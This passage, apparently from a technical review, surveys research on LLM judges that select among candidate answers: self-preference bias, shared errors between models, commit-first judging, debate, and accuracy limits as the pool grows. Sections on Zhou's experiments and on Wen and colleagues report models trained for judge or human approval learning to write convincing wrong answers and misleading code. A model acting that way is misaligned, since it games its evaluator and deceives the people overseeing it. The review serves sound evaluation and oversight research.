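A judge may also prefer its own answers because they are more predictable to it, even if it does not recognize them as its own. *Perplexity* measures how unpredictable a text is to a model, and it is usually low for text the model wrote. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) found that nearly all the judges it tested rated low-perplexity answers higher, whether or not they had written them.

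In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked answers to medical questions, and each placed its own answer higher than outside judges did. Revealing which model wrote each answer reduced this bias by about 8%, whereas it should have increased the bias if judges favored answers because they knew who wrote them. Hiding the names therefore does very little to prevent the bias. Judges favored answers from other models in their family about as much as their own.

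Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, found little sign that models favor their own prose. He reanalyzed an experiment in which five older models chose between a person's and a model's description of the same product, research paper or film. The five had also written the model descriptions, so he could test whether each model chose its own descriptions more often than the other four chose them. The difference was 1.9 percentage points (95% interval −0.8 to 4.6). All five did strongly prefer model-written text in general. They chose GPT-4's product descriptions 77% to 95% of the time, while people chose them 36% of the time. This shared preference has little effect in a tournament where models write every answer.

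In another experiment, models answered questions using two passages, one retrieved and one written by a model, and Żatuchin did find a marked preference for the model's own passage. A passage that a model writes about a question also contains the answer the model would have given without it, so the preference may be for that answer rather than for the style. The product descriptions all drew on the same facts, so there was little to disagree about. Two small experiments cannot settle the matter, but they suggest that agreement on content may matter more than shared style.

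### When the judge's own answer may be better

A judge can also favor its own answers because they are better. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, separated the two explanations using tasks that a program could grade. They looked at pairs containing the judge's answer and another model's, where only one was correct. On math problems, when Qwen2.5-72B chose its own solution from such a pair, that solution was correct 97% of the time. Yet when its own solution was wrong, it still chose it 86% of the time. Both figures can be high because a strong model is rarely the one that is wrong. If the judge's own answer is correct in 96 of 100 such pairs, a judge that always picks itself will be right in those 96 and wrong in the other four.

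Even the 86% does not show that authorship matters, because a model is also likely to misjudge a problem it cannot solve. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, therefore replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and asked again. Over 37,448 pairs, the judges' tendency to choose these substitutes accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference. On the news summaries, GPT-4 favored its own weaker summaries less than those of other models. Some of the larger models remained biased. On factual questions, Llama 3.3 70B rated its own wrong answers 23 percentage points more likely to be better than it rated the substitutes.

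This result is more reassuring about the judges' impartiality than about tournaments. Even if a judge's errors don't depend on who wrote an answer, they still let wrong answers win matches. When one model writes the whole pool, the errors that Roytburg and colleagues subtract matter most.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, compared answers of roughly equal quality instead. Twenty models answered 100 everyday requests, and two others, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored the answers from 0 to 10. Two answers counted as equal if their average scores differed by at most 0.25 points. Each of the 20 models then compared its own answers with equally good ones from other models, in both orders. The researchers recorded how often it chose its own answer both times and subtracted a baseline rate. To measure the baseline, they gave the judge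 pairs of other models' answers, designated one answer in each pair in advance, and recorded how often the judge chose that answer both times. The last column of the table shows how often each judge picked the better answer when the scores were at least 2.5 points apart.

| Judge | Chose its own answer both times | Baseline | Difference | Picked a clearly better answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +30.7 points | 87% |
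| Gemma 3 27B | 56.8% | 41.6% | +15.2 points | 81% |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 39.5% | 37.1% | +2.4 points | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −22.9 points | 84% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.8% | 10.5% | −9.7 points | 55% |

Eight of the 20 models significantly favored their own answers, nine significantly favored other models' answers, and three showed no significant bias. Skill at judging did not prevent self-preference, since LongCat-Flash-Chat was the best at recognizing clearly better answers and also had the strongest self-preference. DeepSeek-R1 rarely chose the same answer when the order of the two answers was swapped, so its low figures mostly reflect inconsistency.

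The baseline corrects for inconsistent verdicts but not for style. A judge that favors bold headings will pick the designated answer in some third-party pairs and its opponent in others, so the effect of headings averages out of the baseline. If the judge's own answers have more headings than most, the method still counts its preference for headings as self-preference. The method also depends on the two scoring models, whose scores had a rank correlation of only 0.66.

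Either kind of preference compounds over the rounds of a knockout, as length bias does. If LongCat-Flash-Chat judged 16 equally good answers, a fifth of them its own, and its own answers won 74% of their matches against the others, one of its own would win the tournament 61% of the time.

Simple changes to the prompt have mixed effects. Yang and colleagues had four strongly biased judges choose a winner on each of five criteria, such as accuracy and clarity, and then take the majority. This reduced self-preference by 31.5% on average. Reasoning before the verdict helped in experiments by Chen, Wei and colleagues, but Roytburg and colleagues found that it increased self-preference in some Qwen models. Rewriting both answers in one style seems more promising. According to Żatuchin, this reduced self-preference by a third to a half in earlier work.

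### One model as writer and judge

Judges also overlook faults in their own answers when the criteria are objective. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) asked models whether programs would pass particular tests. GPT-5 judged 97% of the tests correctly. But when a program failed a test, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to wrongly predict a pass for its own program as for one written by an unrelated model. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the ratio was 1.8. GPT-5 may have already corrected the faults it could see while writing, leaving mainly those it overlooks.

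In a separate instruction-following test that included only open models, self-preference was much stronger when the judge compared answers side by side than when it scored each one alone. Pombal and colleagues suggest that a judge identifies its own answer more easily when it sees another beside it. Comparing answers could therefore make self-preference worse when the pool comes from several models.

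In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 open models on nine kinds of questions, from Sudoku to social science. A model checked answers one at a time, accepting or rejecting each. Its *verifier gain* was the accuracy of the answers it accepted minus the accuracy of all the answers. Suppose 60% of the answers are correct and the model accepts 90% of those. If it also accepts 60% of the wrong answers, 69% of the accepted ones are correct, for a gain of 9 points. If it accepts only 30% of the wrong answers, the gain is 22 points.

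Gains were smallest when models checked their own answers and largest when they checked answers from other model families. Models that were better at solving the problems accepted more wrong answers from themselves and their own family, but slightly fewer from other families. Across pairs of different models, the checker also accepted more wrong answers when the two models' solutions were more similar.

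Lu and colleagues think strong models gain little from checking their own answers because they already do so while writing. They searched the solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1% to 2% of outputs from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. A model that misses a mistake while writing may well miss it again when it checks the finished answer.

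Checking also helped more in mathematics and logic than on questions that depend on knowing a fact. A model can check a completed Sudoku, for example, without being able to solve the puzzle.

These models judged answers one at a time, whereas in a comparison, seeing the other answer may make a mistake easier to notice. Part of the advantage on other families' answers may also arise because weaker models wrote them. A strong model has more errors to remove from a weak model's answers than from its own.

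### Replacing the judge

Buvanesh and colleagues avoided the second problem by keeping the writer the same and changing only the judge. The small model Qwen3.5-4B wrote solutions to math and programming problems, and five judges, including Qwen3.5-4B, scored them in random groups of four. With the larger GPT-OSS-20B as judge instead of Qwen3.5-4B, the share of mixed pairs in the wrong order fell from 17% to 7% in math and from 23% to 13% in programming. The accuracy of the selected solution rose from 67.6% to 75.0% in math and from 57.0% to 71.6% in programming.

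Qwen3.5-9B, a larger model from the writer's family, also reduced bias and improved accuracy on both sets, so the gains did not require a judge from another family. Gemma-4-E4B is a better test of changing the family because its ability is close to that of the writer, Qwen3.5-4B. On the programming problems, Gemma's squared bias was 0.17, compared with 0.18 for self-judging. Only Gemma ordered the pair correctly in 7.7% of cases, and only Qwen3.5-4B did in 6.2%, so changing the family mostly exchanged one set of errors for another. Greater ability therefore probably explains much of the improvement with the larger judges.

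An outside judge can be less accurate than the writer and still select better answers. Suppose 30% of the answers in a pool are correct, 50% contain mistakes the writer can recognize, and 20% contain a mistake it cannot. When the writer judges its own answers, a correct one beats a recognizable mistake 85% of the time but beats the unrecognized mistake only 35% of the time. The unrecognized mistake beats the recognizable ones 85% of the time. A weaker outside judge picks the correct answer over either kind of mistake 60% of the time, and a stronger one does so 80% of the time. The table shows the chance that a knockout with one verdict per match returns a correct answer.

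| Answers in the pool | The writer judges | Weaker outside judge | Stronger outside judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 44% | 39% | 57% |
| 16 | 40% | 48% | 84% |
| 64 | 27% | 58% | 96% |

On random mixed pairs from the original pool, the writer is right 71% of the time and the weaker outside judge 60%. The writer also does better in tournaments of four answers, but the outside judge does better with 16 or more because its errors do not favor one particular mistake.

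A real weak judge is unlikely to be right 60% of the time on every pair, and it may usually prefer the wrong answer on questions beyond its ability. Judges generally do better on tasks they can solve themselves. Chen, Wei and colleagues found correlations of 0.71 to 0.90 between models' accuracy as solvers and as judges. Before replacing the model that wrote the answers with a different judge, a developer could test both models on the same pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer, all written by the first model, and count separately the pairs that the first model misjudges every time.

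An outside judge also helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the writer, which can happen even when the two come from different families. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar two models are by

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is how often two unrelated models with the same accuracies would choose the same answer by chance. Two models that each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly should choose the same option 65% of the time, including 1% when they choose the same wrong option. If they actually agree 80% of the time, their similarity is 0.42.

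Goel and colleagues then had nine judges mark written answers to 8,707 difficult questions as right or wrong without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with correlations between similarity and marks of 0.35 to 0.65 after adjusting for the models' accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, even though the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions, at 51% to 41%.

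The same study found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. If that trend continues, the judges strong enough for the hardest questions may also be the most likely to share the writer's mistakes.

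## Wrong answers with convincing reasoning

Even if every answer had the same length, tone and format, the judge would still have to work out which one is correct. In an example from *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (Gozel, 2026), Claude Opus 4.8 scored programs that had to merge touching intervals, so that (1, 2) and (2, 3) become (1, 3). One program also merged intervals with a gap between them, turning (1, 2) and (3, 4) into (1, 4). The judge found the faulty line, described its effect correctly, and cited it as a reason for full marks.

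A judge without a reference answer can solve the problem itself or only check whether the answer looks right. The second approach takes less work, but a wrong answer from a capable model often has orderly steps and a conclusion that seems to follow from them. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found that judges without a reference tend to give generous ratings because most answers seem strong on their own. Selection then favors wrong answers whose errors the judge misses, and correcting for length or style does not remove those errors.

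### How far acceptance can exceed accuracy

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured how strongly training and selection exploit this weakness. The study is separate from *OpenDeepThink*. Its judges accept or reject one answer at a time, so the results apply only indirectly to pairwise matches. A program checks every answer against a known solution or a set of tests, and the judge never sees the results of these checks.

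The *false-positive rate*, f, is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts. The *false-negative rate*, m, is the share of correct answers that it rejects. If a is the accuracy of the answers, the judge's overall acceptance rate is

a(1 − m) + (1 − a)f

The *judge-truth gap* is this acceptance rate minus the true accuracy of the same answers. Subtracting a leaves

gap = (1 − a)f − am

or (1 − accuracy) × false-positive rate − accuracy × false-negative rate. In one of the experiments, 20.9% of the answers were correct, and the judge accepted 65.1% of the wrong answers and rejected 3.6% of the correct ones. The gap was therefore 0.791 × 0.651 − 0.209 × 0.036, or about 0.51. The judge accepted 72% of the answers although only 21% were correct.

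The gap is at most 1 − a, because f is at most 1 and m is at least 0. It can reach 0.80 at 20% accuracy but only 0.10 at 90% accuracy, so hard questions leave the most room for a judge to accept wrong answers. But a small gap does not prove that the judge is good, because the two kinds of error can cancel. If half the answers are correct and the judge is wrong about 30% of the correct answers and 30% of the wrong ones, the gap is zero.

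### Training a model to satisfy its own judge

In Zhou's main experiment, the small model Qwen3-4B answered grade-school math problems and judged its own answers. It had to answer in a fixed format with its built-in reasoning turned off, which kept its accuracy low. In each training round, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 problems. Training then made answers like the accepted ones more likely and answers like the rejected ones less likely.

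Training a model to win the judge's approval raised the judge's acceptance rate on 1,319 test questions from 72% to 94%, while the model's accuracy stayed at about 20%. After training, the gap between acceptance and accuracy was 73.5 percentage points, close to the maximum of 79.1 that the model's starting accuracy allowed. When the training rewarded correct final answers instead, the acceptance rate was not inflated and accuracy rose by about three percentage points. The judge's reward therefore caused the inflation, not the training method.

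The wrong answers that the judge accepted after training were shorter on average than those it had accepted before. They were neatly structured but contained faulty arithmetic. A correction for length bias would not have caught them, and a penalty on long answers might even have made the judge more likely to accept them.

The effect was much smaller where the model was usually right, as the bound requires. When the model could reason before answering, its accuracy before training was 76% to 88%, depending on its size, and the gap after training was 0.09 to 0.13. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, accuracy was 89% and the judge accepted slightly fewer answers than were correct.

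The inflation does not always occur when accuracy is low. Zhou repeated the training five times with Gemma 3 12B as both writer and judge. In three runs, acceptance rose from about 65% to between 81% and 86% while accuracy stayed near 24%. In the other two, acceptance fell or barely changed. Answers became longer in the three inflated runs but not with Qwen3-4B, so length would be an unreliable warning sign.

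### The same errors with other judges

The wrong answers that Qwen3-4B learned to write might have exploited a quirk of that one model. Zhou tested this by giving the model's answers from before and after training to judges that were not used in the training. The table shows how many wrong answers each judge accepted. The last column shows how much more often the judge accepted correct answers than wrong ones.

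| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training | Correct minus wrong acceptance, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the writer) | 65% | 91% | 31 and 6 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 59% | 83% | 36 and 10 points |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% | 38 and 17 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 57% | 27 and 8 points |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 92% | 21 and 5 points |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma unanimous | 44% | 55% | 31 and 9 points |

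Every judge became worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones. Even a panel requiring approval from models of three families accepted an average of 65% of the wrong answers across three training runs, and 55% in the most favorable run. The panel members tended to accept the same wrong answers, so requiring unanimity helped less than it would have with independent judges.

Using the panel as the training reward did not help either. The share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted rose from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by Qwen3-14B, which was not on the panel, rose from 56% to 85%. The writer had apparently learned to produce errors that look right to language models in general.

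These figures allow a rough estimate for a tournament. Suppose a judge accepts correct answers with probability t and wrong ones with probability f, and the system decides a match between a correct and a wrong answer by two separate verdicts, with a coin toss if they agree. The correct answer then wins with probability

1/2 + (t − f)/2

For Qwen3-4B, this chance falls from 66% before training to 53% after. A side-by-side comparison could do better, since Landesberg found that GPT-5 could often pick the better of two answers it had scored equally. It could also do worse if the trained model's errors look more convincing than correct answers. Zhou's experiments do not show whether it does better or worse.

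### Selection without training

A tournament selects among answers without retraining the model that wrote them, so Zhou also tested best-of-n selection on 120 recent programming problems from LiveCodeBench. The even smaller Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each problem and judged them one at a time. The selector returned a program that the judge had accepted, if there was one, and hidden tests checked whether that program worked.

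The gap between the judge's approval rate and the test pass rate was 0.20 with one program per problem and 0.588 with 16. The pass rate of the selected programs rose only from 27% to 29%, so the judge's approval rate rose from about 47% to about 88%. With 16 attempts, most problems had at least one program that the judge approved, but that program was seldom more likely to work.

The judge had looked more useful in a test on single programs, where it accepted about 88% of the correct ones and 45% of the wrong ones. The disappointing result may be partly due to problems for which none of the 16 programs worked. The judge may also have been better at recognizing easy problems than at choosing among programs for the same problem, as happened with GPT-5's scores in Landesberg's study.

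Other judges of the same programs were also often too generous. With 16 programs to choose from, the gap was 0.378 for Qwen3-8B and 0.522 for Gemma 3 12B. For Llama 3.1 8B, the gap depended almost entirely on the prompt. It was 0.722 with a lenient prompt and −0.106 with a strict one, which led the judge to reject many working programs. Changing the prompt made the judge approve more or fewer of the same programs without making it much better at finding working code.

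The result also held in competition mathematics. Ministral-3-8B wrote 16 answers to each of 30 problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination and judged them itself. With a strict prompt, the gap for the selected answers was 0.348. About 32% of the answers had no readable final result, which could have inflated the gap. But when the model judged only complete and readable answers, one at a time and with no selection, its acceptance rate still exceeded accuracy by 0.143.

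These models are small by the standards of late 2026, but Gozel found a similar effect with stronger ones. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote eight programs per round for 12 rounds, and the best two from each round were the starting point for the next. Half of each program's score came from tests used for selection, and half from Claude Opus 4.8 as judge. On an interval-merging task, 90 of 96 programs in one run and 93 of 96 in another received a high score but failed hidden tests. The tests used for selection happened to contain no pair of intervals that would have exposed the error.

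### Committing to an answer first

The most effective remedy in Zhou's experiments was to make the judge write its own answer before evaluating the candidate. The judge accepts the candidate only if the two answers match. Gozel calls this *commit-first judging*.

Telling the judge to solve the problem does not reliably stop it from accepting wrong answers. With the ordinary prompt, which already included this instruction, the judge accepted 89% of the trained model's wrong answers in a sample of 128 questions. A stronger prompt to recompute the answer and reject the candidate if uncertain lowered this to 71.9%. Requiring the judge to state its own answer before making any comparison lowered it to 1.2%, even though the candidate was visible the whole time. Hiding the candidate until the judge had solved the problem worked equally well, with the judge accepting about 1% of the wrong answers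 and 97% of the correct ones on the full test set.

If the judge reaches its answer independently, a wrong candidate can match it only when the judge makes the same mistake, so the false-positive rate cannot exceed the judge's own error rate on those questions. Qwen3-4B solved 93% of the problems when working as a judge, so its false-positive rate should have been at most 7%. With the recompute prompt it was 71.9%, which suggests that the candidate influenced the judge's supposedly independent calculation.

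The experiment favored the method because the judge was much better at solving the problems than the writer. The same model played both roles, but as the writer it had to answer without its built-in reasoning and was right about 20% of the time, while as the judge it could solve 93% of the problems. In a tournament where the writer has already reasoned at length, the judge may have no such advantage. Extra computation may also explain part of the improvement. When Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma as the writer, the judge that solved the problem first could write up to 2,048 tokens (word pieces), while the ordinary judge could write at most 256.

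The improvement was smaller on the programming problems. With 16 programs per problem, committing first reduced the gap from 0.378 to 0.227 for Qwen3-8B but increased it from 0.588 to 0.637 for Qwen3-1.7B, which usually committed to a wrong solution. With the larger Qwen3-14B as judge, the gap was still 0.225.

Programs are harder to match than numbers because two correct programs can look completely different. In most of these tests, the judge committed to a sketch of an algorithm and still had to decide whether the candidate was consistent with it. An essay or a research plan has no single final answer to match. Zhou suggests that a judge could instead commit to a list of criteria or write executable tests, but did not try either.

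In Gozel's results, the effect of committing first depended on the judge's own solution. On the interval task, committing first reduced the number of high-scoring but faulty programs from 90 and 93 in the two runs to zero in both. On a task that involved parsing written durations, it increased the number from 37 and 41 to 50 and 75. The judge's own parser accepted malformed durations, so programs with the same fault received high scores. In one run, the final programs passed exactly the same share of the hidden checks as the judge's solution. Two other tasks were so easy for Claude Sonnet 5 that no gap appeared with either method.

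A weaker model can be the safer judge for a particular task. When Gozel asked the judges to solve the interval task directly, Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded once in three attempts and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded every time. Haiku was also much harder to fool with the ordinary method, giving a high score to only four faulty programs out of 96. Three attempts are too few for a precise estimate, but they suggest that Opus's success with the commit-first method may have been partly luck. If Opus had committed to one of its faulty solutions, it might have selected a program with the same fault.

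This kind of test costs only 3 pence for Haiku and 15 pence for Opus across all four tasks, but it requires sample tasks with reliable hidden checks. Few developers appear to use commit-first judging. Gozel examined the default judges in eight common evaluation frameworks and found the method in none of the 24 configurations to which it could apply. In nine of them, the judge was instructed to work through the problem step by step with the candidate already in view.

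### Using a committed answer inside a match

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) tested whether GPT-4 judges math answers better if it solves the question first. GPT-4 compared pairs of answers to ten math questions, each in both orders, for 20 verdicts. With the ordinary prompt, it treated a wrong answer as correct in 14 of them. That fell to six when the same prompt also told it to solve the question first, and to three when it solved the question in a separate prompt and then saw its own solution as a reference.

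GPT-4 could solve at least some of these questions when it saw them alone, but the answers it was comparing misled it. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4's own worked solution often repeated the exact mistake in one of the answers. The sample is tiny and the model is old, but the result suggests that showing a judge two answers side by side does not by itself stop it from following a wrong argument.

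In a tournament, the judge would need to solve the question only once, before the first match. If only one answer in a match agrees with the judge's solution, that answer wins. If both or neither agree, the judge compares them as usual. In a knockout of eight answers, this adds one solution to the seven comparisons and can make some of those comparisons unnecessary.

Suppose the judge solves 70% of the questions correctly. On another 10%, it reaches a wrong answer that also appears in the pool, and on the remaining 20%, it reaches a wrong answer that does not. If every pool contains a correct answer, a correct answer always wins on the first 70% of questions and never wins on the next 10%. On the remaining 20%, the tournament works as before.

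This strict rule adds little when the judge is the model that wrote the answers, working under the same conditions. If the model gets a question right in 30% of its attempts, the answer it commits to as judge will also be right 30% of the time. In a large pool, some answer will usually match the committed one and win the tournament. The winner is therefore about as accurate as a single attempt, even though the pool almost certainly contains a correct answer. If the judge committed many times and used its most common answer, the method would be much like majority voting.

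The method is therefore most useful when the judge can solve problems that the writer often gets wrong, because the judge is a stronger model, has more time to reason or can use tools. But if the judge is almost always right, the system could skip the tournament and return the judge's own answer. If the judge is often right but still makes mistakes, it may be better to treat its committed solution as evidence that it can overrule. For example, the judge could find the first step where its solution and a candidate differ, then check that step.

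A wrong solution can mislead a judge even when it is only supplied as a reference. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) gave five models a false reference solution while they marked answers to physics questions. All five became less accurate on structured questions. In the worst cases, every model gave zero marks to a fully correct answer because it differed from the reference.

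### People as judges

Human judges can also accept convincing errors. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that people are likely to approve. The training used automatic stand-ins for human judgments because asking people about every answer would cost too much. Human participants then evaluated answers from before and after training, without knowing which were which.

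In one experiment, the model answered questions about a long passage, and people had three minutes to evaluate each answer. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, people accepted 41% of its answers before training and 65% after. With a more general reward model, the acceptance rate rose from 47% to 70%. On programming problems, where people had ten minutes and could run tests, the rate rose from 30% to 48%. The model's correctness barely changed in any of the three experiments.

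The trained models made their errors harder to find. When they argued for a wrong answer about a passage, their arguments were more consistent and their invented evidence was more believable. Their wrong programs were more complex and less readable, and often passed every test participants wrote. One passed 27% of the full set of tests, while an earlier program whose fault people found easily passed 58%. Participants spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so lack of effort does not explain the result.

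The time limits made evaluation harder, and both models were small and are now old. Training also differs from a tournament, which can only select from what the model already writes. But most chat models have had training that rewards human approval, so a pool of their answers may contain persuasive errors before the tournament begins. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026) found that language models ranked high on perceived persuasiveness but much lower on the logical quality of their arguments.

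*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024) studied selection for persuasiveness directly. Judges chose between two answers to a question about a story they could not read. Language models that had read the story argued for one answer or the other. The models wrote up to 32 versions of each argument, and another model selected the version the judge was most likely to find persuasive.

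In one setup, called consultancy, the judge heard from a single adviser, who was equally likely to argue for the correct or the wrong answer. Choosing the best of more versions of the adviser's argument made advisers more persuasive, but it helped those with the wrong answer more, so the accuracy of the judge, GPT-4-Turbo, fell. With the best of 16 versions, it was right only 54% of the time, and human judges were right 78%.

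Selection had the opposite effect in a debate, where one model argued for each answer. More persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, because selection improved the arguments for the correct answer more than those for the wrong one. When each side used the best of 16 versions of its argument, GPT-4-Turbo judged correctly 76% of the time, compared with 48% without any arguments. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60%.

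Taking the majority of three verdicts from GPT-4-Turbo raised its accuracy in debates by about four percentage points, but more votes did not help further. In consultancy, where the judge hears only one side, repeated votes lowered accuracy by up to half a point. This would be expected if the judge's mistakes were partly random in debates but mostly consistent in consultancy. Pooling the votes of several people improved accuracy in both setups.

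A match between a correct and a wrong answer is partly like a debate, because the judge sees a case for each. Khan and colleagues found that the most common error by human judges in consultancy, where the judge hears from only one adviser, was failing to get key evidence from an adviser arguing for the wrong answer. A competing answer can supply that evidence. The debaters may not need to reply to each other, since model judges were most accurate after one or two rounds, and in the first round each side writes its argument without seeing the other's.

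However, every debate included someone arguing for the correct answer, whereas many tournament matches are between two wrong answers. The debaters could also quote the story, and a program marked which quotations were genuine, a check that answers in an ordinary tournament usually lack. When Khan and colleagues removed the quotations and left only the arguments, GPT-4-Turbo became less accurate in both setups because lying was easier.

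## What happens to the winner as the pool grows

A larger pool is more likely to contain a correct answer, but it also contains more wrong answers that might fool the judge. As the pool grows, the winner's accuracy can keep rising but fall further behind pass@N, level off, or decline. Only a decline is overoptimization in the strict sense. In the other two cases, a larger pool wastes compute but doesn't lower the winner's accuracy.

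A calculation with invented numbers shows all three outcomes. A model answers correctly 30% of the time, and a judge scores each answer separately. Of all answers, 6% score 10 (2% correct, 4% wrong), 35% score 9 (20% correct, 15% wrong), and 59% score 8 (8% correct, 51% wrong). A strict system returns the answer with the highest score and breaks ties at random. A lenient one picks at random among the answers that score at least 9, or among all answers if none does.

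| Answers in the pool | At least one is correct | Lenient system is correct | Strict system is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 51% | 40% | 39% |
| 4 | 76% | 49% | 47% |
| 8 | 94% | 53% | 47% |
| 16 | over 99% | 54% | 42% |
| 64 | over 99% | 54% | 34% |

As the pool grows from two to four answers, both systems improve but fall further behind pass@N. The lenient system then levels off at 54%, the share of answers scoring at least 9 that are correct. The strict system peaks at 48% with six answers and then declines toward 33%, because a large pool almost always contains an answer that scores 10, and only a third of those answers are correct.

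### Tournaments among up to 128 answers

Buvanesh and colleagues tested V1's tournament on pools of 8 to 128 answers, with GPT-OSS-20B as both writer and judge. As the pool grew, the gap between the winner's accuracy and pass@N widened from about 5 to 11 percentage points on LiveCodeBench and from about 6 to 11 on the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament. The winner's accuracy still rose modestly on both. Increasing the judging budget did not close the gap, because accuracy leveled off at every pool size.

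To find out why, the researchers measured the *ranking error*. This is the share of mixed pairs (one correct answer and one wrong) in which the wrong answer's final score is at least as high as the correct one's. They then applied the split into bias and variance introduced earlier, where p is the chance that a given pair comes out in the wrong order:

p = p² + p(1 − p)

The ideal value of p is zero, so p² is the squared distance from the ideal, or squared bias. The other part, p(1 − p), is the variance of the outcome from one ranking to the next.

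The two judges in the earlier example are each right on 80% of mixed pairs. The first has a 20% chance of error on every pair, so its squared bias is 0.04 and its variance is 0.16. The second is always wrong about the same 20% of pairs, so its squared bias is 0.20 and its variance is zero.

Squared bias includes some error that averaging can remove. The first judge has some squared bias even though it is more likely to pick the right answer in every pair. If averaging lowers its error rate from 20% to 5%, its squared bias falls from 0.04 to 0.0025. This is why squared bias fell at first as the judging budget grew, then flattened. The rest came from pairs in which the wrong answer had the higher average score.

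Buvanesh and colleagues also propose SCORPIO, a method without a bracket. It shuffles the pool into groups of four, and the judge scores each group's answers together. SCORPIO repeats this with new groups and averages each answer's scores. On the mathematics problems and a set of logic puzzles, its best accuracy was 2 to 7 points higher than the better of V1 and separate scoring. But across two models and three sets of problems, the selected answer's accuracy leveled off an average of 14.3 points below pass@128.

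Scoring answers together can remove errors that the judge makes when it scores them alone, as one of the mathematics problems shows. The problem asks for the smallest possible product of three positive numbers, which is 1/576. Of 128 solutions, 45 gave this answer and 67 gave 576 because they relied on the false assumption that each number was greater than 1. Majority voting would select the wrong answer. When the judge scored one of the wrong solutions alone, it gave full marks 19 times out of 20. When it scored the same solution in random groups of four, it gave a 1 or a 2 in 17 of 20 cases. In one of these groups, the judge detected that the final answers differed and then found the faulty assumption.

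Other errors persisted however often the judge scored the pool. Between the 10th and 20th rounds of scoring, variance fell by 19% to 28%, while squared bias changed by at most 8%. After 20 rounds, squared bias made up 66% to 87% of the ranking error. The researchers fitted a curve to the falling variance and, assuming squared bias would stay constant, estimated that it would make up 91% to 99% of the error remaining after unlimited rounds.

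These percentages describe the whole ranking, but selection depends only on which answer ranks first. Suppose a pool contains 50 wrong answers, and the judge always ranks one of them above every correct answer and the other 49 below. The ranking error is only 2%, yet the system always returns a wrong answer. A small bias can therefore greatly reduce accuracy if it puts a wrong answer first.

The way a tournament pairs answers affects the two kinds of error differently. To isolate the effect of V1's preference for close matches, Buvanesh and colleagues compared V1 with a version of SCORPIO that scores random pairs. With GPT-OSS-20B, V1's rankings varied more, probably because close matches are harder to judge. V1 had lower bias on the programming problems but higher bias on the mathematics problems. At larger budgets, random pairing had a total ranking error similar to or lower than V1's.

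Gemini 3.1 Pro, a stronger model, also left a gap. It made eight attempts at each task in Terminal-Bench 2.1 and scored summaries of them in groups of four. The selected attempt's accuracy leveled off about 9 points below pass@8. As with the smaller models, squared bias flattened while variance kept falling. The summaries may have left out details that the judge needed. Because the pool always held eight attempts, the test does not show how the gap changes with pool size.

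One non-tournament method in the study, *recursive self-aggregation*, got worse as the pool grew. In this method, the model reads several answers from the pool, writes a new one that combines them, and repeats this for several rounds. On LiveCodeBench, enlarging the pool from 8 to 128 lowered final accuracy by 6 points. On one problem, 5.8% of the first 128 answers tried to call an unavailable tool, and after ten rounds 40% did. The method picks which answers to combine at random, so this was not overoptimization against a judge. When SCORPIO scored the pool after each round and kept only the better half, the tool calls almost disappeared, accuracy on that problem rose from 40% to 87%, and larger pools became better than small ones.

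### Judges that approve or reject

A system that picks at random among approved answers levels off, as the lenient system in the table does. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives its accuracy on a single question. Let a be the chance that an answer is both correct and approved, and s the chance that it is approved. If the system returns nothing when no answer is approved, it returns a correct answer with probability

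(a / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

The first factor, the share of approved answers that are correct, does not depend on N. The second, the chance that the judge approves at least one of the N answers, approaches 1 as the pool grows. In the table's example, a is 0.22 and s is 0.41, so accuracy levels off and can never exceed 54%. Zhou's test with 16 programs per problem is an extreme case, since the pass rate rose by only two points.

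Asking the judge several times about each answer can lower the limit. If T₁ and F₁ are the shares of correct and wrong answers that a single verdict approves, and T_k and F_k the shares that a majority of k verdicts approves, the limit falls when

F_k / F₁ > T_k / T₁

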